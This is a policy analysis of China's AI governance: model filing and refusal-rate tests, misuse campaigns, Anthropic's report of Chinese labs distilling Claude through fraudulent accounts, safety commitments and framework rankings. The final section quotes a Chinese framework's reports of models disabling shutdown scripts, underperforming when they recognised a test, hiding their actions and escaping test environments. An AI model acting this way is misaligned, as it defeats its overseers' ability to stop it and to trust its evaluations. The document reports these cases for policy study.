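1. The provider works out whether it has to file. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, and the duty applies to those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which takes in almost any general chatbot. A company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public is exempt. One that builds an app on somebody else's filed model usually goes through a simpler local registration.
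2. It checks its training data. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the provider must not use that source. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole collection, and at least 96% have to be acceptable.
3. It prepares the tests. These include a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 categories of risk, and two further sets of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse everything in one of these sets and answer everything in the other.
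4. It tests the model. At least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the forbidden set and no more than 5% of a sample from the permitted set.
5. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, together with its keyword list, test questions and user agreement. Officials there try out the model themselves and can ask for changes.
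6. The provincial office passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision and publishes the names of the services it accepts.

Many questions in the permitted set are about China's political system, history and culture, so a lab cannot pass by making its model refuse to talk about China. It has to teach the model to give acceptable answers, which is more work and gives officials more influence over what the model says.

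By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, so the process has not kept the number of chatbots small. The lab designs and runs most of the tests itself, as platforms did with the self-assessments in the algorithm registry. The main difference is that provincial officials can compare the lab's results with what the model does in front of them.

### The campaigns against AI misuse

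Filing happens before launch, and the CAC uses campaigns to police services afterwards. On 30 April 2025 it announced a three-month, two-phase campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted problems with products and their developers, including unfiled services, poorly managed training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. The second targeted harmful uses such as rumours, impersonation and fake accounts. In June the CAC reported that during the first phase it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and penalised about 3,700 accounts.

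It repeated the exercise a year later. Digital Policy Alert dates the announcement of the new campaign to 30 April 2026 and its first results to 6 July. The official notice, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), gives much higher counts:

| First phase | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI products acted against | over 3,500 | over 14,000 |
| Pieces of content removed | over 960,000 | over 6 million |
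| Accounts penalised | over 3,700 | over 26,000 |

The number of products rose fourfold, pieces of content sixfold and accounts sevenfold. Enforcement may have become stricter, but there were also far more AI products and AI-generated posts in 2026. The CAC does not publish the totals from which it drew these cases, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from stricter enforcement. The counts also do not separate chatbots from crude face-swapping apps.

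Two smaller items in the 2026 notice may matter more to the labs. The first target the CAC listed was failure to file a model. It also removed nine open-source datasets, and although that is a small number, the removals show that officials now treat freely shared training material as something they can take down.

The notice names several companies with approval. Huawei began checking whether generative AI services in its app store had filed, so a distributor now helps enforce the filing requirement. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and Z.ai built a model to catch users who hide their intent over several turns of a conversation. MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek added checks for malicious samples in its training data, which attackers can use to gain hidden influence over a model.

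These campaigns have a theme, phases and inspections, like a rectification campaign. But the 2026 notice presented the leading labs as examples for others to follow. Digital Policy Alert's summary, which describes an investigation "involving" five of the companies, could easily make them look like offenders. A favoured lab can gain from such a campaign, because the notice is free publicity and unfiled competitors disappear from the app stores.

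State favour did not protect every product from penalties. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* records action in November 2025 against apps that did not label AI-generated content, less than three months after the labelling rules took effect. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration penalised three ByteDance products, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for the same violation, according to TechNode (2026).

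### September 2026: Anthropic's accusations

On 10 September, two days after the American agencies' advisory, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on the misuse of its model Claude. One chapter accused seven Chinese companies of covert distillation, which the report defines as an industrial-scale, unauthorised effort to copy a model's abilities, usually through fake accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the labs used resellers that opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment details.

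| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day | How it got the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million | Prompted Claude to write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 | Passed customers' requests to Claude |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 | Passed some customers' requests to Claude |
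| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 | Used Claude to recover and clean up reasoning |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 | Replayed its users' saved conversations |
| SenseTime | not given | not given | not given | Bought transcripts from data vendors |
| MiniMax | not given | not given | not given | Ran a reseller through a shell company |

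The labs mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering. A student model learns more from these steps than from the answer alone, so Anthropic hides the full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it, which Claude can use later in the same conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into text.

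That much was a commercial dispute between Anthropic and its competitors. The accusation that caused trouble in Beijing was that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly used Claude to serve their own customers. In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 customer requests to Moonshot's Kimi that Moonshot forwarded to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers saw Claude's answers and thought they came from Kimi. DeepSeek was more selective, relaying some of the requests that appeared to come from coding tools such as Claude Code.

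Anthropic could read what the customers had sent, and it described several cases:

- A Moonshot user, whom Anthropic considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person. It came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities.
- An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise gave Kimi internal code and working login details from several major Chinese companies.
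- Engineers building a case-management system for a city police force used DeepSeek for a tool that matched people's movements to police records through their national ID numbers.
- An employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek the specifications and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme.

Anthropic competes with these companies and has called for limits on their access to American technology, so it had an interest in making the episode look serious. Outsiders cannot inspect the traffic or check how Anthropic attributed the accounts. But the details are specific, and the Chinese government could check them by asking the police force and the state-owned enterprise.

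### The summons and the investigation

The Chinese press was free to cover the accusation. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (12 September 2026) put the leak of Chinese users' data in its headline, named DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, and included MOFCOM's rejection of the American distillation claims directly underneath.

Within ten days the CAC had summoned all seven companies. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* then reported that the CAC was investigating two of them. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was, according to Sputnik's *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of the Western reports. The officials feared that the relay had exposed military, police and corporate data to the United States. On 23 September,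 Rahmoune's *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (2026) reported that other AI companies had begun their own audits.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and most of the coverage repeats one article. The CAC has published nothing about the case, and neither company had commented publicly when Stan wrote about it. The latest detailed accounts, from 22 and 23 September, describe an open investigation with no decision on a penalty. The CAC's investigation of Didi took a year, so a long silence would not mean that it had dropped this one.

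MOFCOM could defend the labs while the CAC summoned them because the two agencies were responding to different conduct. MOFCOM defended the copying of American models, which helps China catch up, while the CAC was acting against the transfer of Chinese data to an American company, which brings China no benefit. MOFCOM was not promising the labs general protection.

The choice of targets supports this interpretation, because the CAC apparently concentrated on the two companies whose leaks involved the Chinese state. If it had mainly wanted to protect users' privacy, Xiaomi would have been an obvious third target, since Anthropic accused it of feeding users' conversations to Claude. But the examples in Xiaomi's case came from hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages, many of whom had reached its models through international services. Alibaba ran by far the largest operation,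 but it is a weaker comparison because Anthropic did not accuse it of relaying customers' requests.

The CAC seems to have been even less interested in another accusation. Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had built hacking exercises from public data on software flaws and trained on another American model's solutions to them before releasing its bug-finding model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai's staff allegedly chose models with weaker safeguards for this work. Anthropic also warned that a copied model does not inherit the original's protections against misuse. The CAC summoned Z.ai with the others, but none of the reports mentions the CAC asking about dangerous abilities.

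So far the investigation has disrupted the two labs much less than the CAC's review disrupted Didi. Both have released models since the summons, whatever officials have told them in private.

Even the maximum fine under the Personal Information Protection Law, 5% of revenue, could be small for a young lab that has raised far more than it earns. Moonshot has more to fear from a delay to its listing. It had applied only about a week before Anthropic's report appeared, and officials could hold up the listing without announcing a penalty.

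### Does favour protect a company?

National team titles from the science ministry did not protect Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com from regulators, who fined them or made them restructure while they held the titles. The titles had no legal effect on antitrust or financial supervision, which belonged to other agencies.

But officials punished these companies as platforms and largely left their AI work alone. They seem to have favoured AI work more than the companies doing it, so we cannot tell from the old campaign how they would treat a favoured company whose offence was in its AI work.

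September 2026 is a better test of whether state backing protects a lab, because this time the AI service was the problem. Alibaba, Xiaomi and SenseTime, three of the seven companies that the CAC summoned, hold the old titles, and none of them became the reported focus of the investigation. The content of Anthropic's examples explains this more simply than protection does, and MiniMax and Z.ai, which have no title, weren't the focus either. DeepSeek had perhaps the strongest informal backing of any lab, as well as money from the national AI fund, but officials were still in its offices within two weeks.

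State favour therefore did not prevent a summons or an investigation, but it may still affect the outcome. The state has put money into both DeepSeek and Moonshot and wants Chinese models to compete with American ones, which a ban on either company's services would make harder. The absence of any visible restriction after more than two months is consistent with favourable treatment, but also with a slow investigation or a leak smaller than Anthropic suggested. A penalty would help to show whether favour matters, particularly if the CAC treated these labs more gently than it treated Didi for a comparable risk to national security.

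The benefits also give officials more ways to apply pressure. In 2020 Alibaba was already publicly traded and could pay a record fine from its profits. Moonshot, by contrast, needs approval for its listing, and DeepSeek has needed permission to buy foreign chips. Officials can delay either approval without opening a case, and a lab that expects to need more approvals has a reason to comply before officials order it to.

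## What have the labs promised on safety, and what have they done?

Chinese AI companies signed four sets of voluntary safety commitments between May 2024 and February 2026. Three companies signed the first set, from an international summit in Seoul, promising to publish a plan for severe risks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. By October 2025 none of the three had published the plan. Several labs took practical steps in 2026, mostly against the use of their models for cyberattacks.

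### Four sets of commitments

| Date | Convener | Chinese signatories | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | Zhipu (now Z.ai); MiniMax and 01.AI from February 2025 | Publish thresholds for severe risks; do not deploy a model that stays above them |
| December 2024 | AI Industry Alliance, with CAICT | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax | Create safety teams, test models before release, disclose risks |
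| July 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association, led by CAICT | Five companies new to the commitments, among others | As in 2024, plus preventing high-risk misuse and cooperating internationally |
| February 2026 | AI Industry Alliance | 13 companies | Make AI agents safe |

Sixteen companies initially joined the Seoul commitments, according to the UK government, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before a follow-up summit in Paris (MLex, 2025).

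AGORA's archive of AI policy documents has the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks, in effect a frontier safety policy, by the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable" and explain how the company chose them and what it would do when a model reached one. If the company could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

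A company could withhold details from the public if they were commercially sensitive or if publishing them would increase the risk. It was still supposed to share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. A Chinese lab could therefore keep part of its promise by reporting to Beijing, and outsiders would not learn what it had reported.

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides and that works closely with CAICT. The list in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) also includes Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot is not on it. The companies made six promises:

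- to put a named leader and a specialised team in charge of safety;
- to have experts attack each model before release to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming;
- to protect training data and users' data;
- to secure the hardware and software that the models run on;
- to tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries;
- to research frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

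Singer found the wording so close to Seoul's that the Chinese drafters had probably worked from it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites the same document as an example of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. Both texts include red-teaming and transparency, and the Chinese one adds a promise of "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases. The Chinese companies also promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which each company can set for itself, but they did not promise to stop at any threshold. For large models, they would focus their tests on general reasoning and on uses such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A lab could do all of this without testing whether its model helps with a biological weapon.

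Singer suggests that the commitments may omit red lines because the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. After the crackdown on internet companies, strict limits might have looked like more overregulation. If this explanation is right, the crackdown weakened the commitments by making officials wary of scaring companies again.

The revision came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CAICT led the work for the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, state-backed labs and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The revised text in CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds promises to cooperate internationally and to prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues read the second promise as a possible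 reference to catastrophic misuse. Although the revision covers misuse better than the original did, it covers loss of control less well because the drafters removed the words about "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

In the Chinese version of the commitments, self-discipline is the key to winning the trust of society, while in the English version it is the key to "the trust of the international community". The drafters evidently also wanted foreigners to read them.

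It is unclear whether DeepSeek signed the revision. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) write in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the company was conspicuously absent. A reader objected beneath the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, that no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the first round. Zhang and colleagues count five new signatories, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no company had signed. Either way, DeepSeek's promises of December 2024 still stand.

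Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that 13 companies signed the commitments on AI agents in early February 2026. Within weeks, an agent called OpenClaw had spread rapidly in China, and several agencies had warned about leaks, malicious plug-ins and known software flaws. The alliance then began testing the security of the cloud platforms that people used to run OpenClaw.

### What a broken promise costs

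None of the first three texts contains a penalty. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments without any means of enforcing them, so a company that breaks its commitments mainly risks embarrassment.

The Chinese commitments are voluntary too, but CAICT followed up on them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT asked the companies to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risks, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as references. When CAICT published the July revision, it promised to work with the signatories on further disclosure and testing.

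A lab that ignores such a request annoys an institute under the ministry that oversees its industry, and may also be ignoring an early version of a future law. Singer points out that recommendations and a pledge from the alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore have a reason to take these commitments seriously, even though nobody can fine them for a breach.

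In the campaign against internet companies, the demands that worked best were specific and easy to check. The Seoul promise to publish a framework meets that standard, since anyone can see whether the document exists. Most of the Chinese promises are vague and hard to check, because only the company knows whether its baseline is "realistic" or its measures are "appropriate". But no Chinese authority demanded the Seoul framework and followed up, as SAMR did with its order to Alibaba.

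### The missing frameworks

Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, eight months after the deadline. They added that compliance was patchy worldwide.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has given conflicting accounts of whether Z.ai has published a safety framework. In late 2025 it listed the framework as published, with implementation in progress. In July 2026 it concluded in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Z.ai had no published framework and urged the company to produce one. The later finding agrees with that of Elmgren and colleagues and is probably correct.

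The institute gave the same advice to Mistral, a French company that had also signed in Seoul. So companies under Chinese regulation were not the only ones to miss the deadline.

A lab may also do more than it publishes. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without releasing the results. If so, DeepSeek considers these risks real enough to measure, but outsiders cannot tell how good the tests were or whether a bad result would have delayed a model's release.

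### Z.ai's framework for open-weight models

In November 2026, 21 months after the Paris deadline, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a risk framework for open-weight models near the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapts a framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab that reached version 2.0 in July. Five of the contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.ai.

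Most safety plans assume that a developer can watch how people use its model, block abusers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A lab gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights. Tse and colleagues go through risk management in six stages and replace the steps that depend on it.

1. *Identification.* The developer lists the harms that open release makes worse. These include deliberate misuse and accidents, such as a customer weakening a model's safeguards while retraining it for a harmless purpose.
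2. *Thresholds.* The developer adopts the yellow lines (early warnings) and red lines (unacceptable outcomes) of the Shanghai framework. They cover cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, among other areas.
3. *Analysis.* The developer checks whether the model has crossed a yellow line. It does this before training, before release and, as far as possible, afterwards. Testers should assume that a capable adversary will modify the model and measure the worst it could then do.
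4. *Evaluation.* The developer puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how it may release the model.
5. *Mitigation.* The developer reduces the risk, mainly before release. Tse and colleagues favour filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because a user cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired.
6. *Governance.* The developer assigns responsibility for decisions inside the company. Companies that host, adapt or build on the model need arrangements of their own.

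| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable even if others modify the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards | Release in stages, or only to vetted users |
| Red | The model has crossed a red line | Suspend or postpone release |

A model can also enter the red zone after release, for example if somebody discovers a dangerous ability in it. Hosting platforms and potential victims then have to limit the damage.

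The developer sets a threshold by weighing where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable in two years if defences improve. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need lower thresholds than closed ones, but they give no numbers and call for "holistic judgment". As a result, two careful teams could put the same model in different zones, and a lab in a hurry could justify putting its model in the green zone.

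Tse and colleagues tie the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. One that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. The paper doesn't define "well below". According to Lawfare, a joint American and British evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly equal to American frontier models of about six months earlier. If that gap were enough, China's best models would avoid the most intensive tests. Yet the developer of an older American model can still block an attacker because the model runs on its servers, while a Chinese lab can't do so once its model has been downloaded.

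The first two stages also differ. The red lines include loss of control, but the list of risks leaves it out, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

The framework only makes recommendations to developers in general, so it does not bind Z.ai to follow the six stages for its next model. Tse and colleagues do not name anyone at the company who would assign the zone or could stop a release. Of what the Seoul commitments call for, Z.ai has now helped publish a method and a set of thresholds, but not a promise to hold back a model that exceeds them.

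Even so, critics can now compare Z.ai's actions with a document that carries its name. If the company stated the zone of its next GLM model and published the tests behind that decision, that would be a much stronger sign of commitment.

### What the labs did in 2026

Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3, the model that found more than 2,400 software vulnerabilities, roughly as the framework recommends for the yellow zone. In August 2026 Z.ai opened access in stages, citing the risk that attackers could use the same skill. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and a wider group then got access, including through Z.ai's developer interface. According to Tse and colleagues, the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

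Anthropic had also restricted access to Mythos, its own bug-finding model, but it never published the weights. Z.ai's delay gave defenders a head start, after which anyone could download the model. The benefit depends on how long the delay lasted and how many flaws the partners fixed during it. Z.ai also co-wrote the published account, which does not include the partners' findings or any result that would have stopped the release.

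Concordia AI (2026) reported on 29 October that Moonshot had taken steps to curb the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence. Days later, Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Restrictions on Moonshot's own service do not apply to people who run a downloaded copy, and they can also weaken any restrictions trained into the model. The curbs will therefore probably work better against casual misuse of the Kimi app than against a skilled attacker with suitable hardware.

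ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as Douyin and Seed, ByteDance's model-building team. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), its head is Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department seems to match the safety team with a named leader that ByteDance's cloud business promised in December 2024.

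But the department grew out of a data team from 2023, and most of its reported work is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. That could still help with severe risks, since Tse and colleagues trust data filtering more than any other safeguard. But none of the reported tasks involves removing dangerous biological or cyber material, or testing finished models for dangerous abilities in those areas.

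The changes at Z.ai and ByteDance became public in mid-August, about a month before the CAC summoned seven labs over Anthropic's accusations, so the summonses can't have prompted them. Moonshot acted afterwards, but the reported investigation concerned leaked data rather than cyberattacks, so there is no clear link in its case either.

### How the labs compare with American and European ones

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's index from July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

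| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
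| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three leading American labs are clearly ahead of the Chinese ones. Among the other companies, nationality explains little. The three that failed overall are American, Chinese and French, and Z.ai and Alibaba both finished above xAI and Mistral. No company scored higher than D+ on existential safety, which covers planning for systems that match or exceed human abilities. All three Chinese companies failed that category, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral.

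The Chinese labs scored higher in the areas their government checks. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- for current harms, better than Meta. That category includes tests of how models respond to unsafe requests, the labelling of AI-generated content and users' privacy, all of which Chinese regulators police. The two labs got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. Chinese law does not yet require either. The institute attributes their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment, not to the labs' own safety leadership. Its reviewers criticised the labs for deferring entirely to government guidance on extreme risks, which they called "complete passivity".

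The index partly measures openness, because the institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. This probably lowers Chinese labs' scores, since they send many of their documents only to regulators. To reduce the bias, the institute gave the reviewers an explanation of Chinese rules. It also surveyed all nine companies, and Z.ai was the only Chinese one to reply. Some indicators reflect the institute's own views, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for the time being. The index omits Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance, and its evidence predates the changes of August to November.

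Western commitments are not very stable either. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Outsiders noticed these changes because the American labs still publish far more than the Chinese labs. A Chinese lab that has never published a threshold can change its policy without outsiders noticing.

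Grades also fell for some Chinese and American labs after the previous edition in winter 2025. Z.ai fell from D to D-, and DeepSeek and xAI both fell from D to F. Meta rose from D to D+.

### What tests of the models found

CAICT's tests of 15 open-source coding models show what the models themselves would do. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai's GLM family and two from DeepSeek, according to the newsletter ChinAI. CAICT tried to get harmful programs out of them in several ways, by asking for new code or for changes to existing code, and also checked for ordinary errors. It then rated each model:

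| Rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

AI Safety in China reported that testers without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. Defences against more sophisticated requests were weak. These results are from 2025. Newer models may refuse more often, but they are also better at programming.

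CAICT published most of the results without the models' names, so customers can't avoid the two high-risk models and their developers face little public pressure. But at least five of Alibaba's Qwen models must have been at medium or high risk, because eleven of the fifteen models were and only six came from the other two companies.

In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark. In its first results of 2026, which were for agents that run on users' devices, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks. Years of content rules may have made labs better at controlling a model's text than its actions.

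Concordia AI runs a monitor of frontier risks that evaluates models independently of their developers. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the monitor, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version's methods could account for some of the rise. Concordia has some ties to the industry, since it also writes frameworks with Z.ai and Shanghai AI Lab, but its findings are critical of the industry.

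Foreign governments have tested Chinese models too. A joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 measured its capabilities, and a model six months behind the frontier in 2026 can be a capable hacking tool. Britain's AI Security Institute found that users could easily get around DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. A government can run such tests on any open-weight model without the developer's permission and name the model when it publishes the results.

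## Does state pressure lead labs to manage severe risks?

The campaign against internet companies had little lasting effect beyond the conduct that regulators named and checked. If AI labs respond in the same way, they will filter forbidden content carefully, because they need the CAC's permission to launch, but neglect tests for severe risks, which no regulator demands. If the same engineers do both jobs, stricter state checks on content could even leave them less time to test whether a model helps with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

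### A toy model of the problem

A toy model shows when this would happen. Its numbers are invented and do not describe any real lab. The lab chooses how much effort to put into content filtering (e1) and severe-risk testing (e2). Each unit of effort earns a reward, w1 or w2, such as permission to launch, a contract or freedom from official trouble. The lab's net benefit is:

w1 × e1 + w2 × e2 − (e1²/2 + e2²/2 + e1e2/2)

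The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. The term e1e2/2 makes work on one task raise the cost of the other, as it would if both needed the same staff and chips. The lab does best when a little more of either effort would cost exactly what it earns, which gives:

e1 = (4w1 − 2w2)/3

e2 = (4w2 − 2w1)/3

| Rewards | Content filtering (e1) | Severe-risk testing (e2) | Total effort |
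|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = 1, w2 = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| w1 = 1.5, w2 = 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| w1 = 1.5, w2 = 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the model, raising only the reward for content filtering doubles filtering and halves testing for severe risks. Total effort still rises by a quarter, so an outsider who counted the lab's safety staff would see an improvement. If the reward for filtering (w1) reached 2, the lab would stop testing for severe risks. Raising both rewards increases both kinds of work.

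The result depends on the term e1e2/2. Without it, stricter content rules would leave severe-risk testing unchanged. If tools built for one job made the other easier, the term would have the opposite sign, and stricter content rules would increase severe-risk testing too.

Some evidence supports each version. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Several people also told them that a shortage of computing power leaves less for testing. This supports the crowding-out version, although people who want Washington to relax its chip controls have a reason to make this argument. But a lab that has built systems to log conversations and block abusive users for the CAC can also use them against someone asking about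 pathogens.

Severe-risk testing at Chinese labs could be scarce because content rules crowd it out, or simply because nobody rewards it. It is impossible to tell which from the labs' low grades for risk assessment, because nobody measured this testing before the content rules took effect in 2023. In both cases, the way to get more of it is to raise w2.

### What the state checks

The most demanding check is the assessment before launch. Its criteria are in GB/T 45654, the April 2025 version of TC260's Basic Security Requirements. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but in practice a company has to follow it because its filing depends on passing the assessment.

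The standard's 31 risk categories, which Zhang and colleagues group under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability, leave out severe risks. TC260 had gone further in an earlier version in February 2024, telling providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and pointing to models that replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons.

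In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines for AI emergencies, a few months after Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response. Under the guidelines, companies should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and report significant incidents to regulators. AI Safety in China reports that the highest of the four severity levels includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security, and the second-highest includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The newsletter found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks but nothing on loss of control or other dangerous misuse. It still expects the reporting channels and response teams to be useful if regulators turn to those risks later.

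Severe risks appear mainly in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is advisory. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces how the framework's wording changed. In the first version, from September 2024, TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. Version 2.0, released a year later, described a sudden "leap" in intelligence that could precede these behaviours, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. It also warned that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Its acknowledgments name Alibaba and Huawei, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so at least one leading developer of open-weight models knew of these concerns through its involvement with the framework.

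TC260 released version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 14 September 2026, Xinhua reported. The new version describes much of what earlier versions treated as a future possibility as having already happened. One box describes models that were ordered to shut down but disabled the shutdown script to finish their task. Other models recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of test environments and entered real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to interrupt a model and the validity of safety tests. It also notes that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot update every copy.

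The same framework makes innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among AI's safety risks. TC260 promises to study common guidelines on catastrophic risks, so it has no agreed rules to enforce yet.

The CAC and other agencies took a more practical step in May 2026, when they issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks.

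| Document | Legal force | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | No specific duty |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised October 2025 | Binding, but no new duties for AI developers | General support for monitoring AI risks |
| GB/T 45654 (April 2025) | Recommended, but part of the filing process | Not among the 31 categories |
| Emergency response guidelines (September 2025) | Guidance | Brief references to cyberattacks |
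| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidance | Operational loss of control |
| Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Advice | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control |
| Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Advice | Also deception of testers, resistance to shutdown, autonomous cyberattacks |

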